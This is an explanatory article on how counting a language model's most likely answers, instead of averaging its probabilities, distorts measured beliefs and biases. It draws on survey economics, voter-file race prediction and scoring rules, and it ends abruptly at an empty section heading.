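# How argmax and categorical answers distort aggregate measures of AI model beliefs

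## Model answers, probabilities and the totals built from them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. To find out what a model treats as true, what it values, or whether it favours one group of people over another, researchers often ask it a long list of questions, record one answer to each, and add up the answers. They then use the total as a measure of the model's belief, value or bias.

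Before a model writes the first word of an answer, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The answer shows only the most probable word, or one picked by a random draw, so a lean of 51 to 49 and a lean of 99 to 1 can leave the same record. Adding up a thousand such records does not recover the probabilities, and the total can make many slight leanings look like a firm conviction.

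### From prompt to answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the path from a prompt to an answer. The model maps each token of the prompt to a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that work out how the tokens relate to one another. The last stage gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For token k with logit x_k, the probability is

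p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. The software then picks a token by a lottery weighted with these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

T is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, ignoring all other tokens. The odds of "Yes" are 1.5 to 1, and changing the temperature raises those odds to the power 1/T. "Yes" then gets 69% at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.1 and 55% at 2. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting picks the token with the highest probability instead of drawing one at random. This rule is called argmax, and sampling gets closer to it as the temperature approaches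 zero.

The model's weights are the same in all of these cases, so Keeling and Street doubt that a distribution of answers can show anything about a model's confidence unless the temperature is the one its developers used in training, typically 1. They have the same worry about top-p sampling, a common setting that limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.5, "Yes" passes the threshold by itself in the 60/40 example, so a nominally random draw returns "Yes" every time.

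If a model assigns 60% probability to "Yes" and 40% to "No", researchers can record different results depending on the method they use. Argmax always gives "Yes". Sampling at temperature 1 gives "Yes" in about 60 of 100 tries, and a researcher who samples only once gets just "Yes" or "No". Both methods yield a categorical answer, which names an option without giving a probability. A researcher can also ask the model to write out a probability. Ideally the reply would be "60%", but nothing guarantees that the written number matches the token probabilities.

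### Three totals

Over many questions, these ways of recording produce three different totals. Here p is the probability of "Yes" on a given question. The last column is for 100 questions, each at 60/40.

| Total | What each question contributes | Result for 100 questions at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax answer share | 1 if p is above one half, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| Sampled answer share | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points |
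| Mean probability | p | 60% |

The sampled answer share equals the mean probability on average, because a draw that comes up "Yes" with probability p contributes p in expectation. Sampling adds noise, which shrinks with more questions or draws. The argmax answer share differs from the mean probability by the discretization bias, which more questions do not remove. The bias is 40 points here, and in general its size depends on how the probabilities are distributed around one half.

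A statement such as "the model answered yes to every question" is consistent with many different underlying probabilities. Readers can interpret it only if they also know the temperature and sampling method.

### The lottery paradox

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A well-informed respondent asked about any particular ticket does best to answer "this ticket will lose". Counting these answers for all the tickets gives 1,000 losers and no winner, although one ticket is certain to win and each answer was reasonable on its own. Adding up each ticket's 0.001 probability of winning gives the correct total of one winner.

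Sampled answers give the right number of winners only on average. If a respondent draws each answer independently with the correct probabilities, one pass through the tickets has about a 37% chance of naming no winner, a 37% chance of naming exactly one and a 26% chance of naming more than one.

The puzzle comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who pointed out in 1961 that a rule permitting belief in anything probable enough conflicts with a plausible principle about combining beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a lottery of 100 tickets and a rule that permits belief in anything at least 99% probable. The rule permits the belief, for each ticket, that it will lose. It also permits the belief that some ticket will win, since that is certain. Under the principle, called agglomeration, anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally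 believe both together. Applying it repeatedly leads to the contradictory belief that every ticket will lose and some ticket will win.

Kyburg rejected agglomeration and held that a person can reasonably have beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as the person does not also believe their conjunction. In 1965, D. C. Makinson published a related puzzle that involves no lottery or threshold. In it, an author believes each sentence of a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors.

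Researchers who total argmax answers rely on something close to the principle that Kyburg rejected. They treat a collection of individually defensible answers as a picture of the whole. The parallel is exact when the answers are unanimous, since "all 1,000 tickets lose" is the conjunction of the individual answers. When the answers are mixed, the error is more arithmetical than logical, but it also arises because each answer leaves out the chance that it is wrong.

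Argmax is also more permissive than the rules that philosophers usually discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the Lockean thesis, under which a person fully believes a claim when its probability reaches some threshold between one half and one. On a yes/no question, argmax uses a threshold of one half. With five options it has no fixed threshold, so an option can win with 30%, and the recorded answer is then more likely wrong than right by the model's own probabilities.

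### Credence and the dispute over model beliefs

The probabilities discussed so far are of tokens, whereas beliefs are about claims. A degree of confidence in a claim is usually called a credence, and whether language models have credences is disputed.

Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive, and they add that the usual measurements might miss credences even if models have them. One reason they give is that the probability of "Yes" is for one word, while "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would all affirm the same claim. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that because developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model had would concern statistical correlations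 between tokens, not the things the tokens name.

That argument does not seem to settle the matter, because a training goal does not by itself determine what a system comes to represent in meeting it. Keeling and Street point to experiments in which a second, smaller network used a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence was true. They caution that a model could contain information about truth without that information working as a belief, let alone as a belief that comes in degrees.

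The human case is less settled than the contrast suggests, because some philosophers deny that people have credences. The encyclopedia's entry on representations of belief cites Gilbert Harman, who thought that people hold very few explicit degrees of belief, and Terry Horgan, who compared the theory of credences to alchemy. The vocabulary alone can also stall a discussion. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a speaker changes "beliefs" to "probability distribution" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors" as the audience keeps objecting.

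Several recent experiments test whether crediting a model with a degree of belief helps to predict what it will do, leaving aside the question of inner states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. The decisions did add some, so the stated probabilities left out information the models had, though the strongest models left out only a little.

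*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on 1,500 cases, 500 each from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Each model received 16 differently worded requests per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the replies, the researchers inferred one number per case, meant to represent the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, a single stated probability accounted for over 90% of that predictive performance. For weaker models, the predictions were less accurate, a single stated probability accounted for less of their performance, and decisions shifted when the same choice was worded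 as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the more capable a model was, the more its decisions resembled a clean threshold, with the model taking one action when its degree of belief was below a certain level and the other when it was above. Such a decision shows which side of the threshold the belief is on, but hardly anything about how far away it is. Categorical answers from better models may therefore add less information about degree to a total, even when the models are asked repeatedly.

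In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each with four graded attributes. The choices were consistent enough that a simple statistical model of earlier ones predicted new ones 80.4% of the time. The language models' own accounts of their choices were unreliable. The attribute they named as most important matched the one that best explained the choice only about 61% of the time.

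These results support a working definition of a model's credence in a claim as a probability that a researcher can elicit from the model and check against both outcomes and the model's other choices. The definition leaves open whether a mental state lies behind the number, so a sceptic can accept it. It is weaker for questions about values or tastes, which have no outcomes, so a researcher can check those probabilities only against the model's other choices.

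### Calibration and post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that calibration is separate from accuracy, because a model that is right only 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 70%.

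The most common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Fraction correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
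|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps add up to an expected calibration error of 0.09, most of it from overconfidence in the top bin. This figure depends on the bin boundaries. It can also be close to zero for a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, even though a user couldn't use that confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be correct.

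Calibration matters for totals because a calibrated model's mean probability is close to the share of claims that are true. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 claims, about 60 of them are true, but its argmax answer is "true" for all 100.

Whether a model is calibrated depends a good deal on its post-training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the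 share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better simply by lowering its confidence on such questions, and training for prediction should already have made such an easy improvement. Post-training pursues other goals, which removes this pressure toward calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated and its post-trained versions were markedly overconfident.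 Users seldom learn how far this applies to the model they are using. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Overconfidence shrinks the discretization bias but makes the probabilities less accurate. As probabilities move towards 0 and 1, the sampled answer share and the mean probability move towards the argmax answer share. If a post-trained model gives 98% to claims that are true 60% of the time, the argmax answer share is 100% and the mean probability is 98%. Both are far from 60%, so their close agreement is not evidence that either is right.

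### Position bias

Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter in front of it. This is called position bias, and the usual precaution is to show the options in more than one order. Freedman and Toni, for instance, presented each pair of profiles in both orders, so that each profile was option A as often as option B.

Reversing the order helps less when only argmax answers are recorded. Suppose a model favours applicant X over applicant Y by 55 to 45 on their merits, and being listed first multiplies an applicant's odds by 1.5. X then gets 65% when listed first and 45% when listed second. The average, 55%, recovers the preference on the merits almost exactly. Argmax picks X in the first order and Y in the second, so X gets 50% of the answers and the total no longer shows the preference. If the researcher had always listed X first, X would have received 100%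 of the argmax answers.

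## What happens to a total when each item is counted by its most likely answer

Under argmax, a "yes" shows that the model gave "yes" a probability above one half, and a "no" shows that it did not. Suppose a researcher asks many yes/no questions and gets "yes" on a fraction S of them. The mean probability, M, is as low as it can be when every "yes" comes from a probability just above one half and every "no" from a probability of zero. It is as high as it can be when every "yes" comes from a probability of one and every "no" from a probability of one half. This gives

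S/2 ≤ M ≤ (1 + S)/2

The mean probability of "yes" can fall anywhere in a 50-point range, whatever share of items have "yes" as their most likely answer. If that share is 80%, the mean can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and even if it is 100%, the mean can be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Counting each question by its most likely answer can also reverse the order of two groups. If a model's most likely answer is "yes" on 90% of the questions about group A and 10% of those about group B, its mean probability of "yes" lies between 45% and 95% for A and between 5% and 55% for B. These ranges overlap, so B could have the higher mean. Suppose each group has 100 questions. For A, the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% on 90 questions and zero on the other ten. For B, it gives "yes" a probability of 100% on ten questions and 49% on the other 90. The means are then 45.9% for A and 54.1% for B. Without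 further information, the shares of "yes" answers settle which group has the higher mean only if they are 100% for one group and 0% for the other.

That example is contrived. If the probabilities in both groups have the same spread and shape, the group with the higher share also has the higher mean. But a researcher who has only the categorical answers can't check whether the spread and shape are the same.

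The cutoff need not be one half. A respondent who loses more from a wrong "yes" than from a wrong "no" has reason to answer "yes" only above some higher probability c, and the range becomes

cS ≤ M ≤ c + (1 − c)S

With a cutoff of 0.9, a unanimous "yes" means the mean is at least 90%, while a unanimous "no" means only that it is below 90%. If the researcher does not know the cutoff, an answer share strictly between 0% and 100% puts no limit on the mean. Extra options also widen the range. With K options, an option can be the most likely answer with a probability barely above 1/K and can lose with one just under 1/2, so its mean lies between S/K and (1 + S)/2, where S is the share of questions on which it is the most likely answer. An option that is the most likely answer to every one of a thousand five-option questions could have a mean probability of little more than 20%.

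Economists worked out this arithmetic for surveys of people long before language models existed. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989) considered surveys that ask people whether they expect to do something, such as take a job or have a child. He assumed the best case, in which all respondents know their true probability of doing it and name the more likely outcome. Even then, if a share S of respondents answer "yes", the share who go on to do it can be anywhere from S/2 to (1 + S)/2. For example, if everyone has a 51% chance of doing it, everyone answers "yes" and about half of them do it.

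Manski used the result to question whether a gap between people's stated intentions and their later behaviour shows that they predicted badly. In a US fertility survey, 40.5% of women intended in 1970 to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. The demographers Westoff and Ryder suggested that the women had failed to foresee how unfavourable the times would be. But the women could have been predicting as well as anyone could, because the bound allows the share who had more children to be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

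Outcomes can still contradict an answer share. In a survey of the US high school class of 1972, Manski found that 17% of the young men expected to be taking vocational or technical courses a year later. If those answers were their best predictions, at least 8.5% should have done so, but only 5% did. Either many of the answers were not the best available predictions, or some event pushed a large part of the group in the same direction, which Manski thought unlikely. He proposed asking for probabilities, because their average estimates the outcome itself instead of a range 50 percentage points wide. A larger survey would not narrow that range, so Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, treats this as an identification problem rather than a statistical one.

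### How a small gap becomes a large one

The bounds describe the worst case. How far an answer share actually differs from the mean probability depends on how the probabilities are distributed. For example, two groups of questions might have normally distributed probabilities of "yes", with a mean of 0.52 for group A and 0.48 for group B, a gap of four percentage points. The table shows the argmax answer shares when the standard deviation in both groups is 0.2, 0.05 or 0.01.

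| Standard deviation | "Yes" share, group A | "Yes" share, group B | Gap in answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points |
| 0.05 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.1 points |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 95.4 points |

For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer share is Φ((μ − 0.5)/σ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. When σ is 0.01, group A's mean is two standard deviations above the cutoff, so nearly all of its questions get a "yes". Nearly all of group B's questions get a "no" for the same reason.

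The gap in answer shares depends on how many questions have probabilities close to the cutoff. If every probability rises by a small amount δ, the answer changes only for questions whose probability was less than δ below one half. Their proportion is about δ × f(0.5), where f(0.5) is the density of the distribution at the cutoff. When probabilities are spread evenly from zero to one, the density is 1 everywhere, so a four-point gap in the means produces a gap of about four points in the answer shares. In the first two rows of the table, the density at the cutoff is about 2 and 7.4, which predicts gaps of about 8 and 29 points. In the last row it is about 5.4, which would predict a gap of only 22 points. The approximation fails there because four points is four standard deviations, so the shift carries nearly the whole group across the cutoff.

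A density below 1 has the opposite effect. If a model is nearly certain about most questions, few of its probabilities lie near one half, so a real difference between two groups can shift the mean probability without changing many answers.

With equal spreads and a cutoff midway between the two means, the gap in answer share depends only on the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. That ratio is 0.2, 0.8 and 4 in the three rows. A gap of 95 points is therefore good evidence that the model leans towards A consistently, since almost every question about A has a higher probability than almost every question about B. It is poor evidence that the model strongly favours A, because a slight lean can produce the same gap if it is regular enough, as in the third row.

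Significance tests do not guard against this mistake. With 1,000 questions per group and a standard deviation of 0.05, the 31-point gap has a standard error of about two points, so it will pass any ordinary test. Passing shows that the gap in answers is unlikely to be luck, but not whether the gap in probability is 31 points or four. If the researcher had instead drawn one answer per question at random, the expected gap would have been the correct four points, also with a standard error of about two, and the study might well have missed it. Argmax can therefore be a sensitive way to detect a difference even though it is a bad way to measure its size.

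Even the direction of a difference between groups is reliable only when the groups have similar spreads. Suppose the model's probabilities of "yes" have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in one group of questions, and a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in another. Argmax gives a "yes" to less than 1% of the first group and about 31% of the second, although the first group has the higher mean.

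### Differences that disappear

If a model gives a probability of 10% to every claim in one set and 30% to every claim in another, argmax counts every claim as a "no". The share of "yes" answers is then zero for both sets. If the model is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 claims in the first set are true, compared with about 300 of every 1,000 in the second. Argmax also removes differences above 50%, since probabilities of 60% and 95% both produce a "yes" share of 100%.

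Forecasters of car sales ran into this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. Surveys asked American households whether they planned to buy a car, and the share that did was a mediocre guide to later sales. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, argued that a household reports a plan when its probability of buying passes some cutoff, an idea he traced in part to the economist James Tobin. Let p be the share of households that report a plan, r the rate at which they buy, and s the rate at which the other households buy. The overall buying rate is then

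x = pr + (1 − p)s

The survey measures only p, the share of households that plan to buy. But households without a plan made most of the purchases because there were so many of them, and Juster found that they also accounted for most of the change in sales over time. If their average chance of buying rose from 5% to 8%, sales would climb but the survey result would hardly change.

In July 1964 the US Census Bureau tested the idea by returning to households that had just answered the usual questions. It asked them to rate their chances of buying on a scale from 0 to 10, with odds attached to each point. Of 451 households, 391 had said they did not intend to buy a car within six months. Juster reports that these households gave an average probability of 7.5% of buying one. Multiplying each group's size by its average probability shows that these 391 households accounted for more than half of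 the sample's total purchase probability.

Their later behaviour supports this. The 300 households that had reported no plan to buy in either the next six or the next twelve months made 32 of the 67 purchases in the following six months. Of these households, the 180 that had given a zero probability of buying over six, twelve and twenty-four months made eight purchases, while the other 120 made 24, a rate more than four times as high. Across all households, stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as stated intentions did. Once Juster included the probabilities in a regression, the intentions added nothing.

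The probabilities were also too low. They averaged 12%, but 17% of households bought a car, even though a strike had made new cars scarce and should have reduced purchases. The average probability was still closer than the share of households that had said they definitely, probably or might buy within six months, which was only 8%. Households also seemed to apply different cutoffs to the same question, which adds to the difficulty of estimating a mean from the share of "yes" answers.

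### When a calibrated model looks overconfident

Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to each of 1,000 claims, 700 of which are true. Under argmax, it answers "yes" to all of them. A researcher who treats the share of "yes" answers as the model's estimate of the share of true claims will find it 30 points too high and may conclude that the model is overconfident or biased towards agreement. If the researcher treats each "yes" as 100% confidence, the expected calibration error is 0.30, even though it is zero for the model's actual probabilities.

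The model's answers are wrong 30% of the time, which matters to a user who relies on them one at a time. But this error rate reflects how uncertain the claims are given what the model knows. Any respondent with the same information who had to answer "yes" or "no" would have the same error rate, and it is not evidence that the model expected all 1,000 claims to be true.

### The origin of the term "argmax bias"

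The term comes from *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). In 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's automatic previews cropped out dark-skinned people in favour of light-skinned ones. The cropping software used a model to score each point of a picture for saliency, meaning how much people tend to look at it, and cropped around the highest-scoring point. Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, noted that in pictures of several people, the scores for different faces usually differ only slightly, yet the software chose the same face every time anyone uploaded the picture. Because a few pictures are shared very widely, a tiny difference in score could decide what millions of people saw.

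Yee and colleagues called this effect argmax bias and argued that it arises whenever a machine learning system turns probabilities into a choice with social consequences. They suggested having the system choose at random in proportion to the scores, or letting the user choose. They left measuring the bias precisely to later work, so their paper does not establish how much of the disparity in cropping came from argmax.

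Like other counts of winners, their own audit does not show how large the differences in score were. They paired random photographs of people from two groups 10,000 times and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. When the groups were white women and Black men, the white woman had it in 63.5% of the pairs. That percentage measures how often the model favoured white women, which is what matters for who gets cropped out.

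### Missing voters in North Carolina

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, using a US voter file that covers about 260 million people. Political campaigns and researchers buy such files from vendors. Many states do not record voters' race, so the vendors predict it, mostly from names and addresses. The file gives each person a probability for each of five racial or ethnic groups, along with a single label, which is almost always the group with the highest probability.

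In North Carolina, voters can state their race when they register, so the researchers could compare the labels of 6.4 million voters with their own answers. About 1.45 million voters (23%) had described themselves as African-American. The labels undercounted this group by 28.2%, or more than 400,000 people, which reduced its share to about 16%. They also undercounted Asian voters by 20.1%, Hispanic voters by 14.9% and Native American voters by 32.8%, and overcounted white voters by 10.1%.

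The shortfall has two causes, miscalibration and argmax. Adding up the probabilities, without labelling anyone, still gives an African-American total that is 16.3% too low, because the probabilities themselves were too low for this group. This miscalibration accounts for roughly 236,000 of the missing voters. Argmax accounts for the remaining 11.9 points, or roughly 172,000 voters.

Suppose that 35% of voters with a certain surname in a certain county are Black and 65% are white. A calibrated predictor gives each of them a 35% probability of being Black, so argmax labels them all white. A group that is small almost everywhere is seldom the most likely answer, even for its own members.

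In 48 of the 50 states, the labels contained fewer people of colour than the probabilities implied. The exceptions were Hawaii and New Mexico, along with Washington, DC. In Hawaii and Washington, DC, where the largest group is not white, argmax inflated the counts of Asian and African-American voters respectively. Argmax tends to inflate whichever group is most common, white or not, and the undercount of people of colour was generally larger where the white majority was larger. Similarly, mostly white counties appeared even whiter in the labels.

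Dong and colleagues list similar effects in other fields. If a user watches horror films 70% of the time and comedies 30%, a recommendation system that has learned this correctly may still recommend only horror. Translation software that has to choose a gender for "doctor" may choose the male form every time.

### Why calibration is not enough

The voter file's probabilities were poorly calibrated, but the paper's first theorem shows that better ones would not solve the problem. The theorem covers calibrated predictors and measures bias as a label's share of the answers minus its mean probability. Subtracting the label's true frequency instead gives the same result on average. The theorem has three parts.

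A predictor with no information about individuals gives everyone the same probabilities, so argmax gives everyone the most common label. A group that makes up 60% of the population is then counted as 100% of it. If the predictor is perfect, the bias is zero. Between these extremes, the bias is at most the predictor's mean absolute error, which is the average of one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.

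With two options and a calibrated predictor, the overcount of "yes" under argmax cannot exceed the mean absolute error. If the predictor gives "yes" a probability p, the correct answer is "yes" with probability p, for an error of 1 − p, and "no" with probability 1 − p, for an error of p. The expected error is therefore 2p(1 − p). Recording the item as "yes" adds 1 − p to the overcount. Argmax does this only when p is at least one half, which makes 2p at least 1, so 1 − p is no larger than 2p(1 − p). Recording an item as "no" only reduces the overcount, so averaging over all items gives the bound.

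For the model that gives 70% to every claim, the bias is 30 points and the limit is 42. The two are equal when the predictor is certain about some items and gives exactly 50% to the rest, with every tie going to the same label. The limit can also be far above the bias, so a large error doesn't guarantee a large bias. If half the items are at 60% and half at 40%, the mean absolute error is 0.48, but the answer share and the mean probability are both 50%, so the bias is zero.

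In simulations with six groups of different sizes, Dong and colleagues found that the smaller groups disappeared from the labels when the predictor had little information. The bias shrank as its information improved. An argmax total is therefore least trustworthy on questions where the predictor has the least information, because there it can mostly reflect which answer is most common overall.

The researchers repeated the test with published data on 4.2 million North Carolina voters and a standard prediction method that was well calibrated for Black and white voters. They added up the absolute gaps between each group's estimated share and its true share. The total was 21.0 percentage points for argmax and 6.1 for the mean probabilities. Argmax undercounted Black voters even though the probabilities, if anything, slightly overcounted them.

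A newer prediction method gave the opposite ranking, with argmax off by 8.2 points and the mean probabilities off by 14.4. The method's probabilities were too low for white voters, and argmax happened to offset part of that error because it favours the largest group. An argmax total can therefore be close to the truth because two errors cancel, but they may not cancel in another data set.

### Accuracy on each item and accuracy of the total

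Argmax remains in use because, if the probabilities are correct, it gives the best chance of being right on each item. The chance that a label is right then equals its probability, so any rule that sometimes chooses a less probable label loses some accuracy. The tradeoff is how much accuracy such a rule loses in order to improve the total.

Dong and colleagues compared several rules on the North Carolina file. A threshold rule labels a person only if their top probability is at least 80%. Sampling draws each person's label at random according to their probabilities. Posterior matching, which the researchers recommend, labels all the voters jointly so that each group's share of the labels equals its mean probability. Within that constraint, it chooses the labels most likely to be right. The last column of the table is the sum of the absolute gaps between each group's share of the labels and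 its share in the voters' self-reports.

| Rule | Labels that were correct | Total gap from self-reported shares |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.8 | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 points |
| Argmax | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Posterior matching | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Sampling | 77.6% | 7.4 points |

The threshold rule looks the most accurate because it left 32.1% of voters unlabelled, and those were the difficult cases. It also gave by far the most distorted total, since the people a predictor can classify confidently belong disproportionately to the majority. Researchers who discard a language model's low-confidence answers before totalling the rest may distort their totals in the same way.

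Sampling and posterior matching both halved the gap. The remaining 7.4 points are miscalibration, which no method of turning these probabilities into labels can remove without outside information. But sampling lowered accuracy by almost seven points, while matching lowered it by only 0.3. To see why, suppose there are 100 yes/no items. "Yes" has a probability of 90% on 50 of them and 52% on the other 50, for a mean of 71%.

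| Rule | "Yes" labels | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100 | 71.0 |
| Posterior matching | 71 | 69.8 |
| Sampling | 71 on average | 66.0 |

Matching requires 29 "no" labels and assigns all of them to items at 52%, where switching from "yes" to "no" lowers the chance of being right by only four percentage points. Sampling also assigns "no" to about five of the items at 90%, where each switch lowers that chance by 80 points.

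The paper's second theorem generalizes this comparison, assuming that the probabilities are the best possible given the data. Argmax, thresholds and sampling all label each item without regard to the others, whereas joint rules label the items together. The theorem shows that argmax is the only item-by-item rule that a joint rule cannot improve on, and that it is optimal only for someone who cares about accuracy and not at all about the total.

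The proof starts with a rule that sometimes departs from argmax. Occasionally, every item in a batch will by chance have the same most likely label, and the rule will assign that label to none of them. If the desired total includes at least one such label, switching one item to it improves accuracy and brings the total closer to the desired one.

The theorem's assumption matters in practice. The voter file's probabilities were flawed, and a joint rule that gave most of its weight to accuracy got 84.6% of the labels right, slightly more than argmax did.

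Joint labelling can give different labels to two people with identical probabilities, and its shares can be right for a whole state but wrong within its counties. Matching the totals county by county corrected the county shares but lowered accuracy to 83.4%. Sampling gets the shares of every subgroup right on average without any adjustment, so Dong and colleagues still consider it useful for some audits and polls.

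Their first recommendation, however, is to use the probabilities directly whenever the task allows it. A campaign deciding whom to send a leaflet needs a label for each voter, but someone who only wants to know how many voters belong to each group can add up the probabilities. Most studies that report what a language model believes or favours don't need labels either, because they publish the total and don't use the individual answers.

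## What scoring rules ask a model to report

Adding up probabilities gives a better total than counting labels, but a researcher must first get those probabilities from the language model. Whether a respondent has a reason to report them depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a report and an outcome into a score. If a quiz gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the respondent does best by naming the most likely answer, however uncertain it is. Under a different rule, a respondent with the same beliefs can do best by giving a very different report.

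### Four rules applied to one belief

A respondent believes that a claim is true with probability p and reports a number q between 0 and 1. The claim then turns out to be true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The four rules below are all losses, so a lower score is better.

Zero-one loss treats a report above one half as "yes" and a report below one half as "no", and assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer. If the respondent's probability of "yes" is p, then "yes" has an expected loss of 1 − p and "no" has an expected loss of p, so the respondent should pick the more likely answer, as argmax does. Reports of 0.01 and 0.49 get the same score because both count as "no".

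Absolute loss charges the distance between q and y. The expected loss is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q. If p is below one half, the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0. If p is above one half, the best report is 1. The rule accepts any number between 0 and 1, yet it gives the respondent the same incentive as a yes/no question.

Brier loss charges the squared distance, (q − y)². The expected loss is

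p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The respondent cannot change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p.

Logarithmic loss is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The slope of the expected loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss is therefore also lowest at q = p.

The table gives the expected losses for a respondent who believes a claim with probability 0.3.

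| Report | Zero-one | Absolute | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

A respondent who assigns an event a probability of 0.3 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42 if they report 0.3, but only 0.30 if they report 0. A respondent who holds 1,000 such beliefs and minimizes expected absolute loss will therefore report 0 for all of them, giving a mean of 0%. Under Brier or logarithmic loss, the same respondent would report 0.3 each time, giving a mean of 30%.

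*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: a scoring rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one. Brier and logarithmic loss are strictly proper because every other report has a higher expected loss. Zero-one loss is proper only in a weak sense, since many other reports have the same expected loss as the true probability, and absolute loss is not proper.

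The two strictly proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a respondent gives a true claim a probability of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier loss hardly changes but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2, so a few such mistakes can dominate the average logarithmic loss.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to test language models, which answer four-option questions and state the probability that each answer is right. A model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The benchmark counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. The p(1 − p) term also limits comparisons between sets of questions, because a higher Brier loss can mean harder questions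 rather than less accurate reports of confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model averages a loss of 0.21 on claims to which it assigns a 30% probability.

### How the cost of errors moves the answer share

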